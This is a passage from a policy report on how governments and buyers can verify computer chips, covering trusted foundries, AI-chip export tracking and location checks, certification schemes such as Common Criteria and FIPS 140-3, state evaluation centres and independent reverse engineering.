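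### Buying chips for the US military

The US defence department sends some of its most sensitive custom chips to a "trusted foundry", a commercial factory that adds cleared staff and security rules to its normal production. In *NDAA 2023 Mandated Independent Review of USD (R&E) Microelectronics Quantifiable Assurance Effort* (Coleman, 2023), 27 experts who reviewed the department's policy for Congress concluded that a trusted foundry keeps classified designs secret but does not, by itself, add assurance that nobody has tampered with the chip. One can reasonably assume, but not prove, that cleared staff have not sabotaged it. The scheme reached the 12 nm generation in March 2023, and the department had no plan to extend it to finer ones. NVIDIA's H100 AI chip, announced in 2022, uses a 4 nm-class process, so the scheme could not have produced a chip like it.

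The alternative is called microelectronics quantifiable assurance, which Coleman sums up as trusting data instead of humans. Modern factories record a lot of data about each wafer to control quality. Independent analysts could search the same data for signs of tampering, such as an unexpected delay or a batch that the factory treated differently.

A congressional committee preferred this approach because it would let the department use ordinary commercial factories. The department had said it could not plan a transition until someone proved that the new method was at least as protective as the trusted foundry. The committee worried that no method could meet that condition, since any security model is hard to prove. The panel recommended using both.

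It also objected to the word "quantifiable", because it thought people can evaluate assurance from evidence but cannot measure it. The sampling formula for destructive inspection, for example, gives a precise probability of catching an altered chip, but only after someone has assumed how many chips the attacker altered and that the microscope would reveal the change.

In 2023 the new method was still a prototype with few resources, and it depended on foundries agreeing to share their data. The department was developing it for custom and programmable chips, but not for the off-the-shelf commercial chips that make up the vast majority of chips in its systems. The panel also thought that past efforts had protected the wrong stages. It rated the making of masks and wafers as the least vulnerable part of an advanced chip's life, and design, verification, packaging, testing and configuration as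 the most vulnerable. That broadly agrees with the NIST and Maryland ranking, which rated designers a greater collusion threat than manufacturers. This helps the department, which has more influence over the most vulnerable stages than over a commercial foundry.

The newest guidance covers more of these stages. On 25 August 2026, the National Security Agency and the department's hardware assurance laboratories published a catalogue of threats to custom chips and a set of recommended practices called Level of Assurance 1. Two further levels are to follow. The following description comes from Rambus, which sells security blocks for chips and so has an interest in the subject. Level 1 is for chips whose failure could meaningfully reduce a government capability while leaving essential operations available. It rates threats by the access, technology and investment an attacker would need, the value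 of the effect, and how well the attacker could target it. Each programme then chooses from protections that include controls on who can edit the design, checks on licensed blocks and design software, and criteria that design files must meet before the programme accepts them.

The department still requires programmes to use accredited suppliers unless they request a waiver. The guidance recommends additional validation if any part of the work happens outside accredited firms. This policy is more realistic than relying on one trusted factory, but it deals mainly with chips made of a single piece of silicon and excludes their firmware. Commercial AI processors are not custom chips, often combine several pieces of silicon in one package, and depend heavily on firmware.

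The evidence the department can get therefore depends on what it is buying. When it orders a custom chip, it can require access to the design files in the contract. When it buys a commercial processor, it is a large customer but rarely the largest, and the vendor can refuse. Outsiders can read the recommended practices but usually not the evidence that a particular chip met them.

### Deciding what may enter a market

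In July 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned NVIDIA over alleged "backdoor security risks" in the H20, an AI chip designed for the Chinese market. According to *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the US think tank CSIS, the regulator cited claims by US experts that the chips could be remotely disabled or used to track users' locations. The summons came a few weeks after the Trump administration reversed a restriction on H20 sales to China.

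The regulator asked for an explanation and supporting documents. NVIDIA strongly denied that the H20 had a backdoor. Neither the accusation nor the denial came with evidence that an outsider could check, so a neutral buyer learned almost nothing about the chip.

NVIDIA would have had difficulty giving a better answer. It could have shown the regulator the RTL and firmware, but inspectors would still have had to confirm that the chips on sale matched them. A remote off switch could be anywhere on the chip, and photographing a whole AI chip could take years with a single microscope. A location check might not need any special circuitry, because a chip that can sign messages and reach a network already has most of what is required. The vendor could add the rest through a firmware update, so even a thorough inspection in July 2025 would not have shown what the chip could do after the next one.

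Since April 2025, India has required makers of internet-connected surveillance cameras to submit hardware, software and source code for testing before they can sell new models there. Concern about Chinese surveillance was a major reason for the rules. Government-approved laboratories check, for example, whether a camera's debug ports are disabled or protected, and whether each unit has its own cryptographic keys. Manufacturers objected to handing over source code and complained that there were too few laboratories to meet demand.

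A company can prepare for India's published list of tests, whereas NVIDIA had to respond to a general suspicion. India's rules also apply to every manufacturer, which makes it harder to use them against one firm for political reasons, although officials could still process some applications more slowly than others. The rules are weak as chip verification because a camera maker usually buys its main processor from another company. The camera maker can say where the processor came from but probably doesn't have its RTL or layout file, so the laboratory cannot examine them. The public can find out whether a camera has passed but has little way to judge how thorough the tests were.

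The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in 2024, covers nearly all products with digital parts that connect to a device or network. It divides them into classes, which determine who has to assess each product.

| Class | Chips and related devices it names | Who assesses conformity |
|---|---|---|
| Default | None by name; most products fall here | The manufacturer |
| Important, class I | Microprocessors, microcontrollers and custom or programmable chips with security-related functions | The manufacturer, if it follows recognised standards or certification; otherwise an outside body |
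| Important, class II | Tamper-resistant microprocessors and microcontrollers | An outside body |
| Critical | Smartcards, secure elements and hardware security boxes | A certification body, if the European Commission makes certification compulsory; otherwise as for class II |

Manufacturers had to start reporting actively exploited vulnerabilities on 11 September 2026, with a first warning due within 24 hours. Most other duties, including the assessments, begin on 11 December 2027. A company that breaks the main security requirements can be fined up to €15 million or 2.5% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

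Authorities can demand the technical file, which includes the product's risk assessment, a description of its design and its test reports. They can also ask for internal documents if they need them to judge whether a product complies. Buyers get a declaration of conformity, a CE mark and instructions for secure use, but normally not the technical file.

The classes may also miss the most important AI chips. A product's class depends on its core function, so containing an important component does not by itself put a product in that component's class. While a root of trust sold as a separate tamper-resistant chip would need an outside assessment, an AI processor containing a similar block might fall into the default class because its core function is calculation. The act also does not generally require anyone to compare finished silicon with the layout file, so even a careful assessor could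 approve a chip in which the foundry had hidden a trojan.

### Following chips after export

The United States restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China, and smugglers get around the restrictions by buying chips through companies in other countries. Jensen Huang, NVIDIA's president and chief executive, told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*). In his prepared statement, he denied that NVIDIA had knowingly sold chips to companies that diverted them (CBS News, 2026, *Read Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's opening statement to the Senate Banking Committee*). Some reports from November call him the former chief executive because NVIDIA announced his resignation on 12 November. He was back in the post by 30 November, and *Nvidia announces expanded export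 control and national security programs* (Dille, 2026) calls him "newly reinstated".

The main legislative response is the Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025. It would require exported AI chips to have a "chip security mechanism" that helps officials detect smuggling. The original bill required location verification to begin within 180 days. It also called for a study of stronger measures, such as tamper protection and ways to slow a chip down, which the government could require within two years.

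The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a different version in March 2026, which Rehman (2026) examines in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*. It gave the government up to a year to impose the requirement and defined the mechanism so broadly that periodic visits to the buyer's site would count, so officials could have satisfied it without any change to the chip. Rehman objects that inspections need to be random or at very short notice, because a company that knows when the auditors are coming can move incriminating items beforehand.

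Congress is close to passing a version of the act. Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, signalled support for a group of chip bills on 3 December 2026, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Negotiators included the act in the annual defence authorisation bill, whose text they released on 8 December. Techkoll's *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026) reported that the bill was due to go to the House Rules Committee the next day and then to both chambers for a final vote. AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that Congress was expected to pass it within days.

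The chip industry has disputed whether tracking would work. In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, of which NVIDIA is a member, called the bill's tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, who co-sponsors the bill, told MIT Technology Review in November that NVIDIA's representatives had privately confirmed they could do the tracking, according to a summary of the interview in Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026). He recalled their reaction as "yeah, of course we can do this".

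Foster had nothing in writing, and NVIDIA did not respond to the magazine's request for comment. But the company's later actions make the account plausible. On 30 November 2026, NVIDIA said it would require "neoclouds" outside the United States (newer cloud companies that mainly rent out AI chips) to use Fleet Intelligence, software it had announced in December 2025 for monitoring chips across data centres. Customers can use it to verify the identity and location of their chips for audits by the Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces US export rules. The tool is free (Martin 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*).

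The association and Foster may both have a point. Checking the location of chips is clearly feasible when the customer cooperates, but much harder when the customer is a smuggler. Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 chips, a small share of the millions that NVIDIA has sold for data centres. NVIDIA would not tell Reuters whether the tool could prevent smuggling, and it continues to visit customers' sites to check that chips are still there.

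### How response times limit a chip's location

EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that Fleet Intelligence uses data from servers and communication delays to assess where chips are. The simplest way to use delays relies on the fact that no signal travels faster than light:

1. A "landmark" server at a known location sends the chip a new random number and starts a timer.
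2. The chip signs the number with its secret key and sends the signature back.
3. The server stops the timer and checks the signature.
4. It calculates the greatest distance that the signals could have covered in that time.

If the exchange took t milliseconds and light travels c kilometres per millisecond, the chip's distance d from the server satisfies

d ≤ c × t / 2

The value of c is about 300 km per millisecond, and the division by two accounts for the return journey. If a server in Singapore gets a reply in 3 milliseconds, the chip must be within 450 km, which rules out China but not Malaysia or parts of Indonesia. If the reply takes 30 milliseconds, the limit is 4,500 km, which includes Shanghai but doesn't show that the chip is in China. Signals in optical fibre travel at about two-thirds of the speed of light, cables take indirect routes, and the chip needs time to sign. These delays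 make a compliant chip look farther away than it is. Several landmarks can narrow the area, because the chip has to be inside every circle.

CSIS reports that critics warn smugglers could deceive such systems with proxies, virtual private networks or artificial delays. This is a serious problem for a system that estimates distance from each delay, since a smuggler could add delays to change the estimate. It is a much weaker objection to the method above, because every proxy and added delay makes the reply slower. No equipment placed between them would let a chip in Shanghai answer a server in Singapore within 3 milliseconds.

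A fast reply shows where the key is, which may not be where the chip is, so a smuggler could defeat the check by extracting the key. A small computer in Singapore with a copy of the key could answer while the chip worked in Shanghai. Location verification therefore depends on the claims about the chip discussed earlier, particularly that nobody kept a copy of the key during manufacture and that the owner cannot extract it.

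A missing reply is hard to interpret. Many data centres use firewalls or have no outside connection, and CSIS notes that large cloud firms rarely run all their chips at once. A chip that doesn't respond may be in a warehouse in Singapore or a data centre in China. Officials could require owners to connect each chip occasionally or accept a visit, but they would then need inspectors as well as servers.

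Regulators also can't learn much about how a chip is used from its location. A chip in Singapore could be used by an American university or rented by a Chinese military contractor. The US Commerce Department has introduced separate rules on remote access, which NVIDIA says it is applying worldwide. Those rules rely on cloud companies knowing who their customers are.

Location checks are cheap compared with verifying the chip. CSIS puts the firmware update at under $1 million and a network of 100 to 500 landmark servers at $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. Divided among the 100,000 chips that Fleet Intelligence covers, the servers would cost $25 to $125 per chip per year, and among a million chips, $2.50 to $12.50. Companies would also have to pay for staff, audits and investigations. CSIS relays another objection, that major hardware changes take two or three years and so could not meet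 the original 180-day deadline. If firmware is enough for a basic check, most of that delay is avoidable, though better protection for the key might require new hardware, which could take that long.

### One state's tracker is another state's backdoor

The H20 dispute and the Chip Security Act concern much the same capability. China's regulator saw a security risk in the possibility that an American chip could report its location, while Congress is preparing to require a mechanism that can detect diverted chips. Officials in Washington might describe the function as a limited check against smuggling, but officials in Beijing, or in a country friendly to both governments, could reasonably ask what else it does.

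NVIDIA presented Fleet Intelligence as software that customers choose to install. Unlike with a secret function, customers know it is there and can watch the traffic it sends. But since 30 November it has been compulsory for neoclouds outside the United States. Buyers that expected to choose whether to report a chip's location may wonder which other optional functions could become compulsory.

The original bill would require the US commerce secretary to ensure that the required mechanisms did not create exploitable vulnerabilities. That might reassure American buyers, but foreign buyers would be relying on an official of the government they were worried about. CSIS recommends that the US standards agency, NIST, lead an independent feasibility review before any mandate. A public technical standard would help outsiders understand how the check should work, but they would still need to know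 whether the chips followed it.

The importing state could learn something by monitoring the chip's connections. If the function is supposed to receive one number and return one signature, a gateway could block everything else. But one particular number could be a hidden command that triggers a trojan, and the gateway could not distinguish that number from a random one.

The gateway could make this much harder by choosing its own random number and passing the chip only a hash of that number and the server's. The server could then no longer choose the exact value that reached the chip. The gateway would return its number with the signature so that the server could check the result. This method would not stop a trojan triggered by a date or a firmware update, and the signature could still leak a few bits of secret data.

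The importing state would therefore have to inspect the function to establish that it does no more than claimed. Its experts would need to read the RTL and firmware, confirm that the firmware on the chip matches the source code, and compare the silicon with the layout file. This is manageable if the function sits in a small root of trust. The experts would have to review the firmware again after each update, unless the vendor made the code permanent and gave up the ability to fix it.

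Such an inspection would show only that the tracking function is limited to its stated purpose. It would not rule out an off switch elsewhere on the chip. The exporting state may also refuse to allow it, because inspectors who study the circuits that protect the key might learn how to extract the key. Rival governments would probably need a formal agreement before either allowed such an inspection, but a vendor could publish the design of the tracking function without one.

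### Are the risks worth it?

Supporters of the Chip Security Act say that location checks would not collect users' data or affect performance. A check that exchanges a random number and a signature could meet that description. But the combined results would show roughly how many chips a country has, where they are, and when it switches on new ones. A foreign government could find that valuable even without seeing any of the chips' calculations. The broader monitoring in tools such as Fleet Intelligence could reveal more. Regulators could reduce the risk by asking only whether a chip is inside an approved region and by deleting the exact response times.

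Connecting chips to an outside service also gives attackers another way in. Owners can limit this risk by sending the messages through a gateway, but an isolated data centre would lose much of the protection of its isolation. Unannounced visits are probably better for those sites.

The risk of coercion is harder to dismiss. The original bill prohibited features that could disable a chip without due process, but an American legal process might do little to reassure an owner in another country. Foster plans to introduce a stricter bill in 2027 that would require a licence to operate advanced GPUs. If the chip itself enforced the licence, the issuing government could stop the chip from working by refusing to renew the licence. Location checks would provide some of the technology and administration that such a law would need, though they do not make it inevitable.

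Foreign chip owners already depend on American decisions. The United States can block future sales, and it could order a vendor to withhold firmware updates. NVIDIA could also revoke an H100's certificates. The chip would still calculate, but it could become useless for confidential computing. A location check adds less to this power than a remote off switch would.

Many buyers may not draw that distinction. CSIS compares the act with the Clipper chip, a 1990s encryption chip backed by the National Security Agency that gave the US government access to the keys. The chip provoked an international backlash, and foreign companies promoted their alternatives as more private. The comparison is imperfect because Clipper was meant to let officials read private messages, whereas a location check need not expose any. CSIS also notes that Spain, Portugal and Switzerland reconsidered buying the F-35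 fighter jet, partly because of concerns about American control through its software.

The number of customers who would leave is uncertain. CSIS expects companies in Europe and Israel to benefit, but a buyer that needs the fastest AI chips has few alternatives for now. China has a much stronger reason to switch and was investing in its own chip makers before Congress considered the act. The greater loss might come later, if other countries developed competitive chips and could advertise them as free of foreign tracking.

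CSIS would prefer a voluntary scheme in which customers who verify their chips get easier access to American technology. Smugglers would not volunteer, so if honest customers can prove their chips' location cheaply, officials could concentrate their visits on those who decline. Some will have good reasons to decline, such as an isolated network, and a visit would let them show another way that their chips are where they should be. A voluntary scheme is also easier for a foreign government to accept, at least while customers can refuse without losing their supply, which NVIDIA's requirement does not allow neoclouds to do.

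## Who could do the checking, and how good is their record?

The evidence a government can demand about a chip could come from vendors, commercial laboratories, state laboratories, independent researchers, or companies that take chips apart for paying clients. None of them appears to have published a full comparison of an AI chip with its design, so their record is mostly with smaller chips, payment terminals and telephone equipment.

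### Vendors vouching for their own chips

A vendor has better access to its design than any outsider, and its engineers know which parts are fragile. But a customer who suspects the vendor of hiding a function in the hardware would be relying on that same vendor to report it.

Flashbots argues that reputation is too weak a guarantee against hidden trojans. A vendor caught hiding one would lose a lot of business, but the chance of getting caught is low if nobody else inspects the chips. Buyers would also struggle to spread their trust among several companies. For its secure-computing features, Intel designs the chip, manufactures it and runs the service that vouches for it.

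In 2025, academic researchers found that attackers with physical access to a machine could defeat several vendors' attestation. This weakness matters most when a state is checking a claim about how chips are used, because the suspected party holds the chips. Flashbots suggests sending each chip a random challenge every few minutes or hours and publishing the signed answers. If extracting a key takes a chip offline for longer than the interval between challenges, the missing answers would reveal the attack. This method would not detect an attack that leaves the chip running.

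Attestation can also fail without anybody touching the chip. The chip signs its reports with a private key, and anyone can read the matching public key in the chip's certificate. If someone found a practical way to work out the private key from the public one, an attacker could sign false reports on an ordinary computer.

A vendor can't replace a signing circuit that is fixed in silicon. It might be able to add a stronger algorithm in firmware, but relying parties would then need a reason to trust the chip's new key. Normally the old key would sign the new one. Once the old algorithm is broken, a forger could produce that signature for a fake chip too, so the vendor would have to enrol each chip in person unless it had done so before the break. If the chip's permanent start-up code also uses that algorithm to check firmware, an attacker could sign malicious firmware and the chip would accept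 it.

Something similar happened with identity cards in 2017. Nemec, Sys and colleagues, in *The Return of Coppersmith's Attack*, examined keys generated by chips from the German company Infineon. The keys were for RSA, a signature method whose public key contains a number N = p × q. Its security depends on nobody being able to find the secret primes p and q. Infineon's code chose only primes of the form

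p = k × M + (65537^a mod M)

where M is a known product of small primes. Only k and a were secret, which left far fewer possibilities than a free choice of p. The team estimated that breaking a 2,048-bit key would take at most about $40,000 of computing. Estonia had issued roughly 750,000 affected cards. It suspended their certificates and moved the cards to another signature method, which the chips fortunately supported. Had they supported only RSA with Infineon's keys, Estonia would probably have had to replace them.

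### Common Criteria and its European version

Commercial evaluation laboratories offer a second opinion. Under Common Criteria, the procedure is roughly as follows:

1. The vendor writes a security target, which states what part of the product the evaluation covers, which threats it should resist and what it assumes about its surroundings. Many vendors start from a standard template for their type of product.
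2. The vendor hires a licensed laboratory and gives it documents and samples. At the levels usual for secure chips, it also gives access to the detailed design of the security functions.
3. The laboratory checks the documents, repeats some of the vendor's tests and tries to break the product.
4. A certification body, often part of a national government, reviews the laboratory's report and issues the certificate.

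About 30 countries recognise one another's Common Criteria certificates, though for most products only at the lower levels. The levels run from EAL1 to EAL7 and measure how closely the evaluators examined the product. A separate scale from 1 to 5 rates the strength of the attacker that the product resisted. Chips for bank cards and passports commonly get a 5 on that scale, after specialists have attacked them with probes and lasers.

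This is the closest outsiders come to routinely verifying chips, and few other organisations can match the laboratories' skills. But the method is designed for a vendor that wants to keep attackers out. Evaluators visit the vendor's design and manufacturing sites to check their security. Like S.A.F.E. reviewers, they do not have to compare the finished silicon with the layout file.

The European version of Common Criteria, EUCC, has applied since February 2025 and replaces the separate national schemes in the EU. Its "substantial" level covers attacker ratings 1 and 2, and its "high" level covers 3 to 5. For the high level, a public authority either issues the certificate or authorises another body to do so. Certificates last up to five years, and the vendor has to watch for new vulnerabilities throughout. This monitoring deals with Common Criteria's old weakness of describing the product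 only as it was on the day of the evaluation. EUCC does not change who hires the laboratory or require a comparison with the layout. Laboratories rarely publish their prices for either version, so a small vendor has to ask for quotes before it can budget for an evaluation.

### FIPS 140-3 and its queue

The American FIPS 140-3 standard is narrower. It covers cryptographic modules, the parts of a product that encrypt data, sign messages and hold keys. US federal agencies need validated modules to protect sensitive information. An accredited laboratory tests the module. NIST's programme then validates "third-party assertions" that the module meets the standard (Celi, Calis and colleagues, 2026), without testing it again. The laboratory and NIST each charge for their part of the work, according to NIST's *Information on CST Lab Accreditation and Fees* (2016). NIST charges extra when a report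 needs more time because it is complex or badly prepared.

ABI Research's *The State of PQC Support from HSM OEMs*, a market analysis, puts the total cost at $200,000 or more and the time at 18 to 30 months, with close to two years in the queue before review begins. For a vendor that sells a million chips, $200,000 is 20 cents per chip. The delay can matter more, because after 30 months an AI chip may be close to being discontinued.

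The queue has become much shorter, however. Lawlor (2025), in slides from the testing company Lightship Security, counted 236 modules in process in September 2025 and about 15 people working on them. NIST had issued seven validations in August and September. At that pace, the 236 modules would have taken more than five years. NIST's *Modules in Process List* for 24 November 2026 has 182 modules, of which 12 were awaiting review. Eight of those had waited less than a month. The other four, all SK hynix storage drives, had waited 11 to 15 months, and the list gives no reason. About 50 modules were back with their laboratories for answers to NIST's questions, so NIST is no longer the only source of delay.

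Two modules illustrate the change. An Intel module spent 341 days on the list up to May 2026, 250 of them waiting for a reviewer, according to *FIPS 140 MIP entry* on sec-certs, a website that tracks certificates. The software company SafeLogic submitted a module on 19 May 2026 (Archer, 2026, *CryptoComply 140-3 FIPS Provider with PQC Submitted to CMVP*). By mid-November, NIST had reviewed it and was dealing with the laboratory's replies.

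Some of this speed may come from checking less. Lawlor reported that NIST planned to shorten the queue with focused reviews of certain modules, such as software at the lowest security level. That is a sensible use of 15 people, but it makes the certificate depend more on the laboratory. *Automation of the NIST Cryptographic Module Validation Program* (Geddis, Gabiam and colleagues, 2026) describes a better long-term remedy: laboratories submit their test evidence in a standard structured form. Software could then check the routine parts, leaving people to judge the difficult ones.

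### What the evaluations missed

In *Thinking Inside the Box* (2008), Drimer, Murdoch and Anderson of the University of Cambridge studied two payment terminals that were common in British shops and had passed Visa's approval process. Switches and a protective mesh guarded the processor and its keys. But card details and the customer's PIN travelled unencrypted between the card and the terminal, and the team could reach that connection from outside the protected area with a thin wire. The terminals therefore failed to protect this data, even though their individual defences mostly worked as intended.

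The British banks' trade body had described the terminals as evaluated under Common Criteria, but they had not been certified. The national scheme had not overseen the evaluation, and the organisations involved refused to release the reports. Drimer and colleagues blamed the incentives as well as the engineering, because a vendor could choose its laboratory and stood to gain from a lenient one.

Two years later, the German security firm SySS found that encrypted USB drives from Kingston, SanDisk and Verbatim could be unlocked without the owner's password. The drives had certificates under an earlier version of the FIPS standard. A program on the computer checked the password and then always sent the drive the same unlocking message. NIST first attributed the fault to this program and not to the module it had certified, which was probably correct but did not help anyone who had lost a drive.

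The Infineon chips behind Estonia's identity cards had both Common Criteria and FIPS certificates. In *EUCLEAK* (2024), Roche, a researcher at the French firm NinjaLab, described another security flaw in Infineon's products. The time that Infineon's code took for one step of an elliptic-curve signature depended on secret values, so someone who had the device could open it, measure its electromagnetic emissions and recover the key. According to Roche, the flaw had gone unnoticed for 14 years and through about 80 evaluations at the highest Common Criteria levels. It affected YubiKeys, small devices for logging in to accounts, and their maker could not update the ones it had already sold.

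These cases do not give a failure rate, because researchers prefer to attack certified products, since breaking one makes a better paper. Uncertified products may well be worse. But the 80 evaluations of related products were evidently not independent chances to find the flaw, as the evaluators used similar methods and, presumably, earlier reports on the same code. A long history of certificates is therefore weaker evidence for a buyer than it appears.

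### Britain's Huawei centre

A state can also set up a laboratory for one supplier. In November 2010, the Chinese company Huawei opened a centre in Banbury, Oxfordshire, under an agreement with the British government. Huawei owned and paid for it. The centre's staff examined Huawei's products for British telephone networks. The signals intelligence agency GCHQ supervised the staff, later through its National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC).

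Parliament's intelligence committee doubted in 2013 that a centre staffed by Huawei employees could be independent. It recommended that the staff should work for GCHQ instead, according to UK Government's *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre* (2013). They remained on Huawei's payroll, but all permanent staff needed the same security clearance as members of the intelligence services. From 2014 a board oversaw the centre, with a senior GCHQ official as chair and a deputy chair from Huawei.

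The arrangement produced blunt criticism of the company that funded it. In 2018, the centre had 38 staff and completed 39 product evaluations, according to the *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2019* (2019). The centre reported several hundred vulnerabilities and other issues to network operators, including some that had persisted from earlier versions of the same products. The NCSC attributed the defects to poor engineering and did not believe the Chinese state had caused them. Sabotage is hard to identify in badly made products because a saboteur could disguise a backdoor as an honest mistake, and an intruder from any country could exploit a real mistake.

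The centre also had trouble showing that it was reviewing the right code. Huawei gave it source code, but the networks ran binaries, which a compiler produces from source code. The centre tried to compile the source itself and compare the result with Huawei's released binary. The two could differ as long as the centre could explain every difference.

Huawei supplied four products for a trial. One, a broadband system, could be rebuilt, but no British operator could use that version because it depended on other software they did not have. Work on the other three showed that the build process in China was disorderly. Build machines contained leftovers from earlier builds, and some tools were so old that their makers no longer supported them. Some tools also gave different results from the same source code. The board concluded that nobody could be confident that the reviewed code was the code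 in the networks. It added that even a perfect match would not show whether the code was secure.

According to the *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2021* (2021), Huawei had provided eight builds that met the NCSC's expectations by the end of 2020, ten years after the centre opened. Huawei had also promised to meet those expectations for all official releases sold to British carriers from December 2020. Software is easier to check than hardware because a laboratory can compile it repeatedly without destroying anything.

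The accounting firm Ernst & Young audited the centre's independence every year. In 2020 it found that Huawei had delivered hardware late for six of nine requests, and that the letter giving the centre's director authority over money and staff had lapsed on 20 December. The HCSEC Oversight Board was satisfied that neither problem had affected the centre's work. It was more concerned about a contractual matter that had limited the NCSC's freedom to choose which products to examine. The auditors did not assess the quality of the technical work, which the NCSC reviewed.

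A change in the supply chain eventually did more damage than any of this. In May 2020, the United States tightened its restrictions on chips for Huawei, so Huawei would have to redesign products around other components. The NCSC advised operators to stop buying certain products because it might not be able to provide enough assurance about them. The British government then ordered Huawei's equipment removed from the country's 5G networks by 2027.

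The public has learned less since then. City AM's *Dorries blamed as Huawei watchdog report goes unpublished for two years* reported that no annual report had appeared since 2021. TelcoTitans' *UK government shutters Huawei oversight committee despite continued presence* reported that the government had closed the board in favour of "stronger departmental governance arrangements". Even in the more open years, a minister declined to list the equipment the centre had evaluated, saying the details were "commercially sensitive", in an answer reproduced by Parallel Parliament. Outsiders could read about the evaluators' concerns but could not repeat any of their work.

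### China's approved list

China's main state laboratory for this work is the China Information Technology Security Evaluation Center. Foreign companies have long dealt with it, and Microsoft agreed in 2003 to let it view Windows source code. Researchers at the US company Recorded Future concluded in 2017 that the Ministry of State Security, China's civilian intelligence service, runs it.

In December 2023, the centre published its first list of products it had found "safe and reliable", which covered 18 processors as well as operating systems and databases. The list included processors from Huawei and Phytium, both under US sanctions, but none from Intel or AMD. Approvals last three years, and government bodies above the township level are supposed to take the list into account when they buy computers.

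The Financial Times reported in March 2024 that companies had to submit their complete development documents and code. This is deeper access than most Western buyers get, and a competent laboratory could learn a lot from it. But the newspaper's sources said the most important criterion was how much of the design, development and production took place in China. That criterion addresses the reasonable concern that a foreign government could interfere, but a processor made entirely in China could still have many flaws. Since the centre publishes only the names and grades, a buyer cannot tell how much a grade depends on security and how much on origin.

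Handing a design to such a laboratory also carries a risk for the vendor, because an intelligence service that finds a flaw may prefer to keep it secret for its own use. The same worry applies to GCHQ, which both protects British networks and spies on foreign ones.

### When the checker needs the right nationality

The United States has begun to apply a similar standard to laboratories. Companies need approval from the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to sell most radio equipment there, and private laboratories test the equipment. According to RCR Wireless' *FCC bans 'bad labs' from certifying devices*, the FCC used to accept a laboratory based on its technical ability, without considering who owned it.

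The FCC's *Promoting the Integrity and Security of Telecommunications Certification Bodies, Measurement Facilities* (2025) changed this. It bars any laboratory that a "prohibited entity" owns, controls or directs. The term covers countries that the Commerce Department designates as foreign adversaries and companies on several US government lists, including lists of Chinese military companies. A stake of 10% or more counts as ownership, and laboratories must report every stake of 5% or more. The main rule took effect in September 2025, but the FCC postponed some of its provisions.

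The change could affect a lot of testing, because about 75% of the devices certified for the US market went through laboratories in China. By the end of April 2026, the FCC (2026) had refused or withdrawn recognition from 23 laboratories. It also proposed to phase out all laboratories in countries that have no reciprocal agreement with the United States, so a laboratory could be excluded for its location as well as its ownership. A final rule from the FCC (2026) created a faster review for certain devices tested in "Trusted Test Labs", which are laboratories in the United States or in countries with such an agreement.

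These laboratories mostly measure radio emissions, and nobody expects them to find trojans. They do receive confidential information about products, and a dishonest one could approve a device that should fail. But a laboratory's ownership doesn't show how competent it is. If China answered with an equivalent rule for chip laboratories, a vendor that sells in both countries might need two evaluations by different people, and each government would ignore the evaluation it had not approved.

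### Researchers and companies that open chips without permission

Universities and independent researchers can buy a vendor's product without its consent. In *Reverse-Engineering a Cryptographic RFID Tag* (2008), Nohl, Evans and colleagues polished away the layers of a chip used in travel cards, photographed each layer through an ordinary microscope and recognised the logic gates by their shapes. They reconstructed a secret cipher from the wiring between the gates. The cipher used a 48-bit key, short enough for an attacker to try every possibility.

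Researchers can also find functions that a vendor has not documented. Skorobogatov and Woods (2012), in *Breakthrough Silicon Scanning Discovers Backdoor in Military Chip*, studied a programmable chip from the US company Actel, by then part of Microsemi. By measuring its power consumption, they found a hidden key that unlocked undocumented functions, which they called a backdoor. Microsemi replied that it was an internal test facility, which the company disabled in the chips it shipped. Outsiders can seldom prove why such a function exists, and the vendor's design records, which might settle the question, stay private.

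The law allows more hardware checking than many researchers fear. The US law against copying chip layouts specifically permits people to reproduce a layout to analyse it, and European law has a similar exception, though contracts can still forbid this. US law also restricts breaking the digital locks on firmware. Good-faith security research is exempt, but officials reconsider that exemption every three years.

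Courts have ruled both for and against publication. In 2008, a Dutch court refused to stop Radboud University from publishing its work on the same travel-card chip. In 2013, an English court blocked a paper on a chip that protects cars from theft, at the request of Volkswagen and others. The researchers had worked out the secret cipher from a program sold on the internet, and the judge thought the program's origin was dubious. They would have been in a stronger position if they had taken the chip itself apart. The paper appeared two years later with one sentence removed. Even a university that wins such a case may choose a different subject for its next project.

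Commercial analysts have better equipment. TechInsights, a Canadian company, opens chips for clients who want to study a competitor or prove that someone has infringed a patent. In 2023, it found that the Chinese foundry SMIC had made the processor in a new Huawei phone with a 7 nm process, which US export controls were supposed to prevent. In 2024, it found silicon made by the Taiwanese foundry TSMC in one of Huawei's AI processors. The companies did not want to discuss these facts about the chips, but TechInsights could check them without the companies' files.

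It could do so because a foundry leaves marks all over the chips it makes. A trojan of 100 gates leaves very few, and without a layout file an analyst has to reconstruct what the circuits do before judging whether any are suspicious. For an AI processor with tens of billions of transistors, that is a much larger job than identifying the foundry. The work can also have political consequences. In October 2025, China put TechInsights on its "unreliable entity" list, which forbids Chinese companies from cooperating with it or giving it information.

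### Access, independence and belief

| Provider | Access | Independence | Who is likely to believe it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor | Its own design files, production samples and test results | None | Existing customers, and buyers with no alternative |
| Commercial laboratory | Samples and whatever the vendor supplies in confidence | Limited, because the vendor chooses and pays it, though a certification body reviews its work | Buyers and regulators in countries that recognise the certificate |
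| State laboratory | Whatever the state can demand as a condition of sale | Usually independent of foreign vendors, never of its own government | That government, its suppliers and perhaps close allies |
| University or independent researcher | Chips on sale and published files | High, unless a funder or a lawsuit interferes | Specialists, especially after another team repeats the work |
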